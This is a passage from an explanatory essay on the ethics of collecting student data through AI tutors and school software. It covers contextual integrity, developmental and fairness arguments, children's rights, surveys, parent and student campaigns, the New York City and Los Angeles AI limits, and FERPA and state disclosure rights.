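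This comparison separates uses of the confession that a vendor could describe as equally educational. If the tutor alerts a counselor because the message suggests violence at home, it does roughly what a teacher would do, since US teachers must report suspected child abuse. If the tutor saves "stressful home life" to a memory file and brings it up in a history lesson months later, the information has moved into a setting where the girl did not offer it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this problem "contextual migration". A rule that limits data to educational purposes could allow this reuse, because both lessons are educational.

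A student who confides in an AI assistant may misjudge who receives the information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research finding that people disclose more to an agent they believe is a non-judging computer. Participants in the 2026 study had detailed views on how an AI assistant should treat what they told it, but much less detailed views about the company behind it.

The main difficulty with Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is deciding which setting applies. An AI tutor is partly like a teacher, a diary and a textbook, and each comparison brings different norms. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that even neutral judges could not settle such questions reliably. Nissenbaum compares a search engine to a library, but Google could describe its users as customers, or as a product it offers to advertisers. Diamantis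 expects companies with money and patience to win over time. Each practice that survives a lawsuit can then come to seem normal, and the theory favours normal practices by default.

The same difficulty affects scholars who support the theory. In *Privacy and Paternalism*, Creel and Dixit imagine that Gaggle flags a message between two students at 8 p.m. on a Saturday because it suggests depression. The software breaks the norms of the setting if that setting is a friendship, but it may not if what matters is that both students are children under adult care.

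Nissenbaum concedes that a settled norm may only reflect what powerful people prefer, and hopes her comparison would expose this. Diamantis objects that she gives judges no ranking of the values they must weigh. His objection is serious for a legal rule but weaker for a district choosing an AI tutor, because the district can use the five categories to ask the vendor factual questions, such as who receives a child's messages and on what conditions.

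Nissenbaum herself identifies another gap. No norm covers signals such as mouse clicks because they seem meaningless, even though software can use them to infer things that norms do cover. For example, few parents have a view on who may know how long their child's mouse hovered over an answer, but most would care who knows that the child is anxious.

### Room to make mistakes

Another argument against collecting data on children is that it raises the stakes of the mistakes they make while learning. In a traditional classroom, most mistakes go unrecorded. Zeide (2017) argues in *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education* that learning platforms remove this protection because they record practice as well as results, and may use the same record to teach, grade and certify a student. She compares classroom mistakes to juvenile criminal records and old bankruptcies, which US law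 allows people to leave behind.

Creel and Dixit contrast two views of childhood. On the paternalist view, adults protect children and make decisions for them, so any chance of preventing harm justifies reading their messages. On the other view, a child's task is to "become herself", which requires exploring and forming friendships without a third party listening. Creel and Dixit also cite the philosopher Kay Mathiesen, who argues that trusting a child gives her a reason to be trustworthy. Surveillance can reduce trust on both sides even when it reveals no problems.

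Software that predicts how students will do can also make choices that are sensible for a group but wrong for an individual student. In an example of Zeide's, 70 percent of earlier students with a certain pattern of answers got the next questions right after watching a new video, compared with 55 percent of those who reviewed old material. The software therefore shows the next such student the video, though the review may have been better for her. If 100 students with that pattern watched the video, 30 would get the questions wrong, and anywhere from none to all of those 30 might have succeeded with the review. Nobody can tell from the percentages which students these are. If the software always picks the video, it also stops collecting the data that could correct its choice.

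Predictions can also cause the results they predict. Suppose software wrongly marks a student as likely to fail algebra, and her school moves her to a slower course without algebra. She doesn't pass algebra, so the prediction appears correct. The school could have used the same prediction to give her extra lessons, so its effect depends on what the school wants. Zeide describes a university president who tried to use predictions to decide which first-year students to encourage to leave, to improve the university's reported retention rate.

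But teachers also label children, and a reputation can follow a pupil from one school to the next. A record of correct answers may help a child whose teacher expects too little of her. An AI tutor that kept no records would have to identify her difficulties again every day. The argument from child development therefore supports deleting practice records when a course ends, and keeping them out of grades, more than it supports collecting nothing.

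Deleting data does not help a student who holds back because someone may be watching now. The girl in Owasso, for example, stopped looking up personal questions on her school laptop. Zeide cites research on this kind of chilling effect, but students may treat a friendly AI tutor differently from monitoring software. Researchers could test for the effect by giving two groups the same tutor, telling only one group that teachers can read the chats, and comparing how often students try hard problems or admit confusion.

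### Power and datafication

Datafication means turning an activity into data that others can sort, compare and use. Critics who focus on power point out that children must attend school, where their ordinary work now produces data. Companies use this data to improve their products and sales pitches, and it sometimes raises the price another company pays to buy them. The children cannot withhold their data and get no share of the gains. In these critics' view, the state is supplying companies with data that belongs to the children.

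According to Privacy International, some software in England compares how long a student takes to answer a question with the times of users across the country, and some schools could enter their own guess at a child's ethnicity in the official record if the parents had not stated it. *Post-Covid-19 Education and Education Technology 'Solutionism'* (2020) discusses the idea that data systems used mainly for assessment and administration treat students as "data objects". It also cites a proposal to treat students as owners of their data who help decide what schools collect.

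Teachers use a platform called Along to put questions to students, who reply in text, audio or video. Only the teacher who asked can see a reply, unless parents or administrators request it. But NEPC found that the user agreement raised serious questions about who else could obtain the replies and why. Its researchers had become interested in such platforms after noticing that several state privacy laws exempt "personalized learning" from their limits on data. A company could therefore avoid some restrictions by offering personalized learning, the feature that needs the most data.

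Defenders of companies that collect student data can answer that schools have long bought from businesses. Textbook publishers and bus operators profit from compulsory schooling, and few people say that they exploit children. Defenders can also argue that a child loses nothing when a company counts her wrong answers, and that the company may use those counts to give later pupils better hints.

The strength of this answer depends on whether the wrong is that companies profit from student data or that they control what children learn. A nonprofit vendor, or a contract like the AFT-Microsoft standard, which bars product development with student data, would meet most of the objection to profit but not the objection to control. Zeide asks readers to imagine an "impossibly perfect world" in which the tools work, contain no hidden bias and use data only for schools. Even then, a company's software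 would decide what a child studies next and what counts as having learned it. Communities debate textbooks in public, but schools often adopt software with little discussion.

The argument about control seems stronger, because it does not depend on showing that any company has misused data. It also suggests a different remedy, which is for independent experts to review the software. NEPC recommends this because students, parents and teachers cannot examine how the software reaches its decisions. Some critics doubt that ethical principles can bring about such changes. Greenhalgh (2023) cites a warning by Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, that people can use the language of ethics "to resist more structural reforms".

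### Unequal errors and unequal exposure

One ethical argument is that collecting data on children is unfair to some of them. The data of poorer students who rely on monitored school laptops, for example, are more exposed. Software also makes more mistakes about some children than others, often because it was trained mainly on data about the majority. Wieczorek, Hosseini and Gordijn (2025), in *Unpacking the ethics of using AI in primary and secondary education*, report that programs measuring engagement have misread the emotions of autistic students.

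Wisconsin uses software to predict which students will not graduate on time. In 2023 the news site The Markup reported that these predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. By the state's own analysis, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

Better software would reduce such errors but could not make them equal in every sense. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another will fail a course. The software catches 80 percent of them in both groups, and half of its flags are correct in both. In the first group it flags 320 students, 160 of them wrongly. In the second it flags 160 students, 80 of them wrongly. The chance that it wrongly flags a student who would have passed is therefore

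160 / 800 = 20 percent in the first group

80 / 900 ≈ 9 percent in the second

The flags are equally reliable, but successful students in the first group are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Researchers proved in 2016 that no imperfect predictor can equalise all of these measures when the underlying rates differ. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters most, and a district that buys the software may not know that its vendor has already made that choice.

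Data can also make a prejudice look like evidence. Creel and Dixit describe a University of Michigan study of ClassDojo, an app in which teachers add or subtract points for behaviour. Teachers who expected certain students to be disruptive could find this confirmed in records they had made themselves.

When AI systems make more errors about underrepresented children, the usual remedy is to collect more data about them, which conflicts with protecting them. Wieczorek and colleagues cite work showing that a school may have too few students from a minority to make reliable predictions about them. These students are also easier to re-identify and may face greater harm if they are. Creel and Dixit point out that immigration officers could buy data about undocumented students if companies sell it to brokers.

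Teachers are biased too, and a program might judge students more fairly than the average teacher. The sociologist Neil Selwyn replies, in work that Wieczorek and colleagues review, that matching human prejudice does not justify adopting a flawed tool. This seems too strict if the tool is clearly better than the teacher, since rejecting it would leave students worse off. But a program can repeat one mistake in thousands of schools, while a teacher's bias affects a few classes and next year's teacher may see the child differently. Districts need error rates for each group of students to compare programs with teachers, and vendors have little reason to publish them.

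### Children's rights

The arguments so far mostly concern the effects of data collection on children, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) is based on adults' duties to them. It gives children the right to privacy, to education, to protection from economic exploitation and to be heard on matters that affect them. It also requires governments to respect parents' guidance, in line with the child's "evolving capacities". The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but is the only UN member that has not ratified it, so US families cannot rely on it in court.

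The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child applied it to digital technology in General Comment 25 (2021), after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. The comment interprets the Convention but, unlike the Convention, does not bind governments. It states that digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or secret, and that children should be able to object to it, including at school. It also calls on governments to ban profiling children for commercial purposes.

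The committee differs most from US law in its position on parents. It objects to educational technology that documents a child's activity and shares it with her parents without her knowledge or consent. FERPA gives parents the rights over their child's records, and Creel and Dixit note that US children have no legal right to privacy from their parents.

Suppose a 14-year-old tells an AI tutor that she thinks she is gay, and her parents ask to read her chats. They may want to protect her from bad advice or from a stranger who has gained access to the account. Her rights to privacy and to a say in the decision weigh against showing them the chats. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, she has a stronger claim to privacy than a six-year-old would because she is older. The UN committee that oversees the Convention also wants parents' monitoring to be proportionate and to take account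 of the child's capacities.

The best objection is that the Convention offers no clear way to rank these claims when they conflict. Adults normally judge a child's "best interests", so the people who want to read the girl's chats may also decide whether reading them is good for her. Many American parents object instead that a UN committee should not come between them and their children. Children can have rights despite these objections, but the objections do show that the hard cases need more specific rules. A school could at least tell students in advance who can read their chats, so the girl could decide what to type.

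Disagreement about priorities seems common. In *Ethical AI for Young Digital Citizens*, Shouli, Barthwal and colleagues (2025) find that young people put autonomy first, parents protection, and AI professionals efficiency and compliance. They also warn that excessive parental monitoring can undermine trust. Norms change as students grow up. In an education dataset used for *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), the most acceptable data flows include a registrar sending grades to parents with the student's consent.

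### The case for using student data

Collecting too little data also harms children, though the harm is harder to see because nobody is notified when, for example, a child's dyslexia goes unnoticed. A teacher with 25 students and a 50-minute lesson has at most two minutes for each student, while software can monitor all 25 at once. Zeide, who is critical of these systems, accepts that they may diagnose problems more precisely than a busy teacher, for example by tracing a poor chemistry grade to an algebra concept the student missed a year earlier.

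Some evidence from schools supports the case for collecting student data. In a randomised trial that the US Department of Education published in 2017, 73 high schools either used an early-warning system or carried on as usual. Staff in the first group reviewed data such as attendance and course failures, then helped the students who seemed at risk. After a year, 10 percent of students in those schools were chronically absent and 21 percent had failed a course, compared with 14 percent and 26 percent in the other schools. The system had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grade averages.

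Opting out can hurt the students who most need help. If a family withdraws its child, the teacher loses a warning that might have helped that child. If many families in one group withdraw, the software also becomes less accurate for those who remain. With 60 English learners, a school can estimate a success rate near 50 percent to within about 13 percentage points. If half of them opt out, the margin widens to about 18 points.

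Privacy rules also take small schools more time per student. If a district must review 100 contracts at five hours each, the work comes to an hour per student in a district of 500, but 36 seconds per student in a district of 50,000. Small schools may also gain most from shared data, because they have too few students to build reliable predictions of their own. Wieczorek and colleagues list this among the possible benefits of AI.

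Strict rules have sometimes hurt the students they were meant to protect. A 2014 Louisiana law barred schools from sharing most student information without parents' permission and made violations punishable by prison. Some schools worried about announcing players' names at football games, and students whose parents had not returned a form risked missing out on a state college scholarship. The legislature loosened the law the next year.

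The technology industry and its allies have long argued that privacy protections should not stand in the way of personalised learning. Hack Education (2015), a blog critical of educational technology, listed articles from that year which argued that opting out was not the solution and that privacy rules must not prevent personalised learning. The writers' interests do not make these arguments wrong. In *Learning Context* (2025), researchers go further, arguing that stronger privacy protection often makes AI tools work less well and reduces learning. They propose measuring how well a tool performs without privacy limits, then adding protections and recording how much performance falls. This would be a good test, provided that the first stage used volunteers.

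Much of the good evidence supports collecting only modest amounts of data. Staff at the schools in the 2017 trial acted on records that schools have kept for decades, and did not need keystrokes or chat logs. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Juan Perdomo and colleagues found in 2023 that the state's software accurately ranked students' risk of dropping out, but they could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation. Information about a student's school and community identified those at risk about as well as individual data did, because dropouts were concentrated in certain schools.

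Teachers can personalise lessons with little software. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) accepts that technology helps teachers set and track individual goals, but does not consider it entirely necessary. *Students prefer personalized, AI-generated educational videos over non-personalized, human-recorded videos* (2026) describes a course that offered personalised videos while minimising sensitive data. It adds that finer personalisation would require collecting or inferring more about each student. Students' preference for the videos does not show that they learned more from them.

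The argument about small schools is stronger, but it is mainly a reason to share the work of reviewing vendors. If a state or a group of districts checks each contract once for all its schools, a school of 300 students can have the same protection as a large one.

### What reviews of the ethics literature counted

A systematic review by Wieczorek and colleagues found 627 documents in October 2023 and kept 48 peer-reviewed sources, published between 2016 and 2023. It sorted the ethical points into 17 themes, 4 about benefits and 13 about concerns. Privacy came up in 36 of the 48 sources.

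That figure counts how often scholars raise privacy, not how often AI tools harm it. The reviewers gave every argument equal weight without examining whether any was valid, as is customary in reviews of ethics. They do point out weak support on both sides. One source claims that AI will improve teachers' practice but gives no reasons, and several others warn of harm to students without giving an example. Another praises AI for reducing paper and travel but leaves out the AI's own environmental impact. The search ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the 48 sources include little about the AI tutors that students use now.

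Other reviews are smaller. *The ethics of using AI in K-12 education*, by Gouseti, James and colleagues, analysed 25 studies from 2010 to 2023. *A Systematic Review of AI Ethics in Education* (2025) covers 34 studies from 2020 to 2024 and finds gaps in empirical validation, geographic diversity and policy implementation. The three totals cannot be added together because the reviews cover overlapping years and may include some of the same studies.

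Many papers repeat a similar list of principles. The list may well be right, but repeating it adds no evidence. Selin Akgun and Christine Greenhow's 2022 article on AI in K-12 schools discusses privacy, surveillance, autonomy and bias, all of which are close to items on Regan and Jesse's 2019 list. Maity and Deroy (2024), in *Human-Centric eXplainable AI in Education*, discuss bias, privacy, consent and autonomy, and cite Akgun and Greenhow for the point that AI in education often collects sensitive data. They recommend clear explanations and strong safeguards, but do not test in a school whether either changes what happens to students.

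*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) tested some of these ideas on 300 adult ChatGPT users, who judged short scenarios based on Nissenbaum's five categories. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgments more than the trustworthiness of the recipient did. But language models can often identify people after their names are removed, so public opinion about acceptable data sharing may rest on a protection that is weaker than people think.

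The tools keep changing, which is part of the problem. Wieczorek explains in *Using ethical scenarios to explore the future of artificial intelligence* that many are still in development, so researchers cannot yet rely on evidence from classrooms. He instead wrote four imagined futures to support the debate. But many schools already use chatbots, and researchers could ask the students. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* (2026) notes that little is known about minors' own views and reports a study that asked pupils whether they agreed with common principles of AI ethics, and why.

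## What students and parents ask for

People who make similar complaints about student data often want different things. A list of tools would satisfy a mother who only wants to know which AI products her son's class uses, but it wouldn't help one who wants him to do his maths on paper, or a family that thinks a software company owes it money.

### The demands and their framings

| Demand | What would meet it | Usual framing | Who has made it |
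|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | A plain account of the tools, the data and the recipients | Privacy | Parent groups and students |
| To choose | A right to refuse, with other work to do instead | Parental authority for parents, autonomy for students | The Lower Merion families, student delegates |
| To own | Control of the data as one's own | Property | Campaigners, and some school systems |
| To limit | Bans on sale, advertising, profiling or AI training | Privacy, protection from exploitation | The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy |
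| To delete | Erasure when a course or contract ends | Privacy, a fresh start | The coalition, the Naviance plaintiffs |
| To be compensated | Money | Property | Families suing software companies |
| To keep AI out | A pause or a ban | Safety, child development | Fairplay, Schools Beyond Screens |

Basing privacy demands on children's rights gives students a say in decisions that parental authority would leave to parents. This matters to a 16-year-old who wants privacy from her parents.

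Describing student data as property is popular but rather vague. New York City Public Schools tells families on its AI policy page that student data "belongs to students and families". California law requires schools' contracts with vendors to state that pupil records remain the district's property. Neither statement describes ownership in the normal sense, since an owner can usually take a thing back or sell it, and a New York family cannot withdraw its child's records from the school system. It is also unclear who would own a vendor's estimate that a girl is weak on fractions, or a message between two students. If families could sell their children's data, the poorest would have the most reason to do so. The rights to see, refuse and delete would give most people what they seem to mean by ownership, without creating a market.

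Claims for compensation have produced little money so far. In the Naviance settlement, an equal split among everyone eligible would give each person less than two dollars. Payment also comes after the fact, and the company can continue the practice unless the settlement requires a change. Still, a company with ten million users has to take claims of a few dollars per user seriously, which gives it a reason to collect less data.

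### What surveys and interviews found

National surveys suggest Americans like some uses of AI in schools much more than they like the data collection. In the 2025 PDK Poll, a long-running survey of attitudes to public schools, nearly seven in ten adults opposed giving AI software access to students' grades and other personal information, while a majority favoured AI tutoring. These answers are compatible, since an AI tutor can run without course grades, as Khan Academy's contract in Arizona shows. But the poll surveyed about 1,000 adults, many of whom have no child in school.

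Students' worries are partly about their relationships with teachers. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2025 survey, half of high school students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. Many parents in the same survey did not know that their child's school monitored students online, so they could not have objected.

Interviews show more of people's reasoning. For *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues showed storyboards to 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany. Each of the eight stories put either the student or the AI in charge of a decision, such as what data to share, and had one good and one bad ending. Participants guessed what would happen, then saw both endings and described how they would feel.

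The students wanted to keep their data private unless sharing it was necessary. They were willing to share it with their own teachers, who could help if they saw a problem, but worried that parents or classmates might see it too. They also wanted to know what data the software shared, who received it and how it would be used. One student took part but refused to be recorded, so the researchers took notes.

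The teachers wanted access to the data and were reluctant to let students decide. One asked, "To what extent is teaching and learning a democratic process?" Another assumed that low performers in particular would not share, which would leave the teacher with an overview of the good students. Suppose that 10 students in a class of 25 are struggling. If 4 of those 10 share their data, along with 14 of the other 15, the teacher's dashboard shows 18 students, of whom 4 are struggling:

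4 / 18 ≈ 22 percent

The true share is 40 percent, and six of the seven students missing from the dashboard need help. This is a real drawback, but the teacher could see who was missing and talk to them, which a state agency that received only the percentage could not do.

One teacher suggested that students might feel less pressure if they did not know that the software would notify their teacher. Withholding this information would deny students the transparency they asked for. Students and teachers disagreed less about access than it first appears, because students objected mainly to sharing results with people other than their teacher. A tool could show results to the class teacher by default and let students decide who else sees them.

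The study is small and cannot settle what students in general want. Most teachers and students in Germany had not used such software, so the participants were mostly reacting to drawings. The researchers' prepared question about data was about teachers seeing it, not companies keeping it. They also discarded any student theme that had no counterpart among the teachers' themes, so the results would omit any demand that only students raised.

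Campbell, Barthwal and colleagues (2025), at Vancouver Island University in Canada, surveyed 252 people for *Investigation of the Privacy Concerns in AI Systems for Young Digital Citizens*. They analysed the answers of 110 parents and educators, and of AI professionals, who numbered 100 according to the abstract and 117 according to the body of the paper. Only 13 people aged 16 to 19 took part, too few to analyse.

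The researchers expected transparency to influence parents' sharing of their children's data, but found only a weak link. People who scored one standard deviation higher on transparency and trust scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower on parental data sharing, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Transparency and perceived risks together explained 2.5 percent of the variation in the sharing score.

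The sharing score can't show whether parents share just as much whatever a company tells them, because neither of the two questions behind it measures whether a parent shares anything. One was about handling data that parents share for their children, and the other was about the importance of young users' consent. The researchers also pooled parents with AI professionals and found many of the participants through personal networks, LinkedIn and Reddit.

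In the same survey, people who scored higher on control over data also scored higher on transparency and trust (a coefficient of 0.36), while knowledge about privacy had almost no direct link to trust (0.08). This fits the idea that people trust a system they can control more than one that somebody has explained to them. But the survey collected answers at only one point in time, so trust may equally lead people to feel in control.

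*Toward Ethical AI* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2025) reports that parents, in written answers to the same survey, worried about companies using children's data for purposes they had not agreed to, such as advertising or political influence. One thought that unauthorised access could harm children "in ways they don't even understand yet". A later paper from the university, *Privacy Ethics Alignment in AI* (Barthwal, Campbell and Shrestha, 2025), with 482 participants, found that young people aged 16 to 19 stressed autonomy, while parents and educators wanted regulatory oversight and lessons about AI.

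### Parents' campaigns

The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy grew out of the fight against inBloom. Leonie Haimson, who had led the opposition in New York, founded it in 2014 with Rachael Stickland, a Colorado parent. The coalition calls for transparency, a ban on commercial uses, better security, rights for parents and students over the data, and penalties for violations. Most of these demands concern how data is handled after schools collect it.

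Other parents want to take their children out of the system. One parent's refusal protects at most one child, but a program can end if enough parents refuse. In 2016, England's school census began asking for pupils' nationality and country of birth. The campaign group Against Borders for Children urged parents not to answer because it feared the government would use the data for immigration enforcement, and the government dropped the questions in 2018. Parents could skip those questions, but an AI tutor logs data as the student works, so opting out of the logging usually means opting out of the lesson.

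Districts have moved in both directions on letting parents opt their children out of school technology. Lower Merion abolished its opt-out from school devices in June 2026. In April, the Los Angeles school board had told its district to set out how parents can opt a child out, del Guidice (2026) reported for Fox News. Langreo and Prothero (2026) report in *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* that one Los Angeles parent called AI unregulated and unvetted and wanted the district to spend the money on staff instead.

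In the largest campaign, Fairplay, a Boston nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, called in April 2026 for a five-year pause on student-facing generative AI from preschool to grade 12 in the United States and Canada. The pause would cover tools that students use themselves, but not a teacher's use of AI to plan lessons. Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026) reports 120 organisations and 142 experts among the signatories. The position statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), lists six things under threat, starting with the privacy and autonomy of students and educators. The others are thinking skills, mental health, teachers' professional role, academic integrity and the environment.

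Haimson's coalition supports a pause too. "It took more than 10 years to ban cell phones from schools," she told Fortune (2026), which also reported a rally at New York's City Hall for a two-year citywide ban. Chicago school board candidates signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

During the pause, schools would check products against five requirements, which ParentMap lists. A product must improve learning without doing pupils' thinking for them, must not be usable for cheating and must never replace teachers. It must also give priority to privacy, civil rights and climate impacts, and demonstrate "absolute safety". No product is absolutely safe, so none could pass if schools applied that last requirement literally. The campaign wants a permanent ban on any product that fails. Opponents could fairly say that the pause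 is in effect a ban. Supporters can answer that schools normally expect evidence before they try something on millions of children, and that vendors have had several years to produce it.

The effect on privacy is less certain than the campaign suggests. If a school removes its AI tutor and students stop using AI, companies hold less data about them. If students use consumer chatbots at home instead, companies may hold as much data, with no school contract to protect it. Nearly two-thirds of high schoolers already used AI for homework in late 2025, so some would surely switch to consumer chatbots.

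### The students' framework

In July 2026, 98 high school students representing all 50 states spent three days in Boston debating and voting on a national policy for AI in schools, and they did not ask for a ban. *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework* (Langreo, 2026) describes the resulting STUDENTS FIRST Act, which is a proposal, not a bill before Congress.

The framework would let students refuse to use AI for an assignment and receive different work. Schools would have to publish opt-out procedures, consult the community before writing AI policies, and review those policies every year. Students accused of misusing AI could appeal, and teachers could not rely on AI alone to set a grade. Parents would have a right to know how their children's classes use AI. The students' first priority was teaching everyone how AI works, which parents in the pause campaign tend to treat as secondary.

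The provisions Langreo lists concern the use of AI much more than the data it collects. Student privacy appears as a topic in teachers' training, and none of the provisions gives students a right to see or delete their chats. That may reflect who set up the event. Day of AI, one of the hosts, provides AI lessons and tools to schools, and staff at another host, the Edward M. Kennedy Institute, turned the students' proposals into the first draft. Students who travel to an AI festival are also probably more interested in AI than their classmates.

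The right to refuse is nonetheless students' clearest request, and it would be more useful than most privacy notices. The framework includes no budget for it. Marissa Donjuan, a delegate from Colorado, told Langreo that the group had not considered where the money for its training plans would come from. Alternative assignments also take teachers' time, which is why the lawyer for the New Jersey districts opposed them.

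### The limits in New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest US school districts both announced limits on students' use of generative AI.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who | About 600,000 children from age two to grade 8, with looser limits in high school | About 378,000 students, in all grades |
| What it forbids | Software with student-facing generative AI, up to grade 8; companion chatbots in every grade | All generative AI tools on district laptops and tablets |
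| What students may still use | Assistive technology; in high school, five pilot tools and career courses | AI on their own devices, outside their school accounts |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI, but not grade, monitor behaviour or decide promotion with it | May use AI on district devices |
| How long | The 2026-27 school year | The 2026-27 school year, or "until further notice" |
| Next step | An advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | A board committee recommends a policy by the end of the school year |

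New York City's high school AI pilots can include at most 50,000 students and five classes per school, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Each tool has a usage limit, such as 15 minutes a week for Quill, a writing program. All high school students must also take two 45-minute lessons on AI. The city exempts technology that a disabled student's support plan requires, and it has promised that English learners will keep the tools they need.

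Parents deserve much of the credit for the change. In June, 29 of the New York City Council's 51 members had written to the mayor that the city's AI guidance did too little on student data privacy and on consulting parents and teachers, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). The chancellor conceded that the draft had "missed the mark", Tech Policy Press (2026) reported. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, writes that parents forced the change. The March guidance already ruled out AI for grading, counselling and monitoring behaviour, according to ABC7 New York's *New York City schools announce AI guidelines for educators, school leaders* (2026), so Hidalgo's claim that it "restricted nothing" is overstated. But it did not remove AI from younger children's classes, which was what parents were asking for.

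In Los Angeles, the parent group Schools Beyond Screens had pressed the school board for months over screen time. When its members came to a committee meeting to demand a moratorium on student AI use, they learned that one already existed. Senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, and board members were as surprised as the parents (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Before the moratorium, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools after lessons on digital citizenship. Experts and students in Los Angeles had mixed reactions to the limits, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

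New York's limits meet the demand to keep AI out, at least for a year, but do less for the other demands. They apply only to generative AI, so they don't cover an adaptive maths program that estimates a child's skills by older methods, although it may collect more about the child than a chatbot does. The city is also switching off AI features in 38 programs, which it did not name when it announced the policy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Neither the mayor's announcement nor the policy page tells the vendors to delete the data those features had already collected. Staff can check in an online portal whether a tool is approved, while the policy page tells parents to ask the principal.

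The Los Angeles ban may increase the data that the district collects. It relies on web-filtering software called Lightspeed, which blocks any site or app in its AI category. An official told LAist, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, that the software also records students' app use "to the second", and that the district plans to show the figures to families, teachers and the board. If a student signs in to a school account on her own laptop, the software blocks AI there too, and the district can track what she does. This may satisfy parents who wanted their children to spend less time with AI, but students who object to being watched lose access to chatbots and have their activity logged in more detail.

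Both districts have also changed course before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York soon followed, but by the summer of 2023 New York's chancellor had embraced it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. AI is harder to remove now because software companies have built it into many ordinary programs, as Klein (2026) describes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. The current limits have firmer political support than the first ones had, and both cities have set up groups that must recommend what comes next. K-12 Dive reported that in August the U.S. Department of Education said limits on school devices are a local decision, so officials in both cities remain free to reverse their limits.

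### When parents and students disagree

Most campaigns speak of "students and parents" as if they wanted the same thing. The students in Boston saw the problem with this, and found the provisions on parents the hardest to write, partly because they were guessing how parents feel and partly because schools have no authority over the home.

The sharpest conflict is over gender identity. A student may use a new name at school and ask staff not to tell her parents, who may believe they have a right to know. In Ludlow, Massachusetts, parents sued after middle school staff used their 11-year-old's new name and pronouns without telling them. A federal appeals court ruled for the school in February 2025, holding that parents' right to direct a child's upbringing did not extend to such school decisions.

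California went further in protecting students. Since January 2025, a state law has barred districts from making staff reveal a student's sexual orientation or gender identity without the student's consent, unless another law requires it. The U.S. Department of Education concluded in January 2026 that the state's education department had violated FERPA by pressing schools to keep such information from parents. California maintains that parents can still ask to see their children's records. In March, the Supreme Court issued an emergency order that let a federal judge's ruling against California's confidentiality policies take effect during the appeal for parents who objected to the policies.

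Both sides have serious arguments. Parents are responsible for their child's health and may be best placed to help, and a policy of not telling them can require teachers to mislead them. But some children have good reason to fear violence or losing their home if their parents find out, and children who expect teachers to report whatever they confide may not tell any adult.

AI tools make the conflict harder to avoid. FERPA lets parents see records, but it does not oblige a teacher to volunteer what a student says in conversation. If the student types the same thing to an AI tutor, the vendor stores it, and the stored chat is probably an education record that her parents can ask to read. Monitoring software can also reveal a student's private information without any request from the parents, as happened when an alert outed the student in Durham.

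A district could treat information about the tool separately from the content of the chats. Parents would learn which products their child uses, what data the vendor keeps and who receives them, which would meet most of their demand to be informed. The vendor would delete older students' conversations after a short time, leaving few to dispute. However, this would destroy the evidence a parent needs if she suspects that a chatbot gave her child dangerous advice. A district could have the vendor keep only conversations that show a risk of serious harm, but it would then depend on the kind of classifier that sent Lawrence officials hundreds of false alarms.

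## The rights to know, see, correct and delete

Most of what families ask for depends on four rights: to know who holds a child's data, to see it, to correct it and to have it deleted. US law grants each only in part. FERPA gives parents rights against the school, and COPPA gives them rights against the company. This division caused little trouble when schools held the records themselves, but the vendor of an AI tutor may hold transcripts, memory files and estimates that nobody at the school has opened.

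### To know

FERPA requires schools to tell parents every year that they may inspect their child's records, ask for changes, refuse consent to some disclosures and complain to the Education Department. The notice describes these rights but does not list the data a school holds. A school must also log the outsiders who receive a child's records, and parents may read the log. But schools can leave school officials out of the log, and districts normally classify their vendors as school officials. So a parent could read both documents without learning that the school uses an AI tutor.

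New York's Education Law 2-d, which dates from the inBloom dispute of 2014, requires every district to publish a parents' bill of rights. The bill must state, among other things, that nobody may sell a student's data and that parents may inspect the whole education record. The more useful part is a supplement for each contract that gives a vendor student data, in which the district must explain what the vendor may use the data for, how it stores and protects them, what happens to them when the contract ends, and how a parent can challenge their accuracy. The district must also explain how the vendor will hold its subcontractors to the same rules, but it does not have to name them, so a parent could learn that a tutoring company has her daughter's data without learning whose AI model the company uses.

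Illinois goes further. Since July 2021, its Student Online Personal Protection Act has required districts to post a list of their contracted vendors, a copy of each contract, and the subcontractors that may receive student data (or a link to the vendor's list of them). Districts must update this information twice a year. With a current list, a parent could trace the fractions question from the tutor's vendor to the cloud host and the model supplier without asking anyone.

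Even a good list misses some AI tools. It covers companies that have a written agreement with the district, so it leaves out a free chatbot account that a teacher opened herself. If a company adds an AI feature to a product already on the list, its entry may not change. A list can also be too long for parents to check. If a district listed 300 vendors (an invented figure), a parent who spent five minutes on each would need 25 hours.

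Under the AFT-Microsoft standard, which Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026, the company has until 6 December to publish a plain-language guide to its educational AI products and answers to common questions about privacy and safety. It must also keep a public list of its subprocessors. The guide will describe the products in general, not the data they hold about a particular child. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's terms, neither families nor districts can enforce the promise to publish it.

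### What parents can learn from privacy policies

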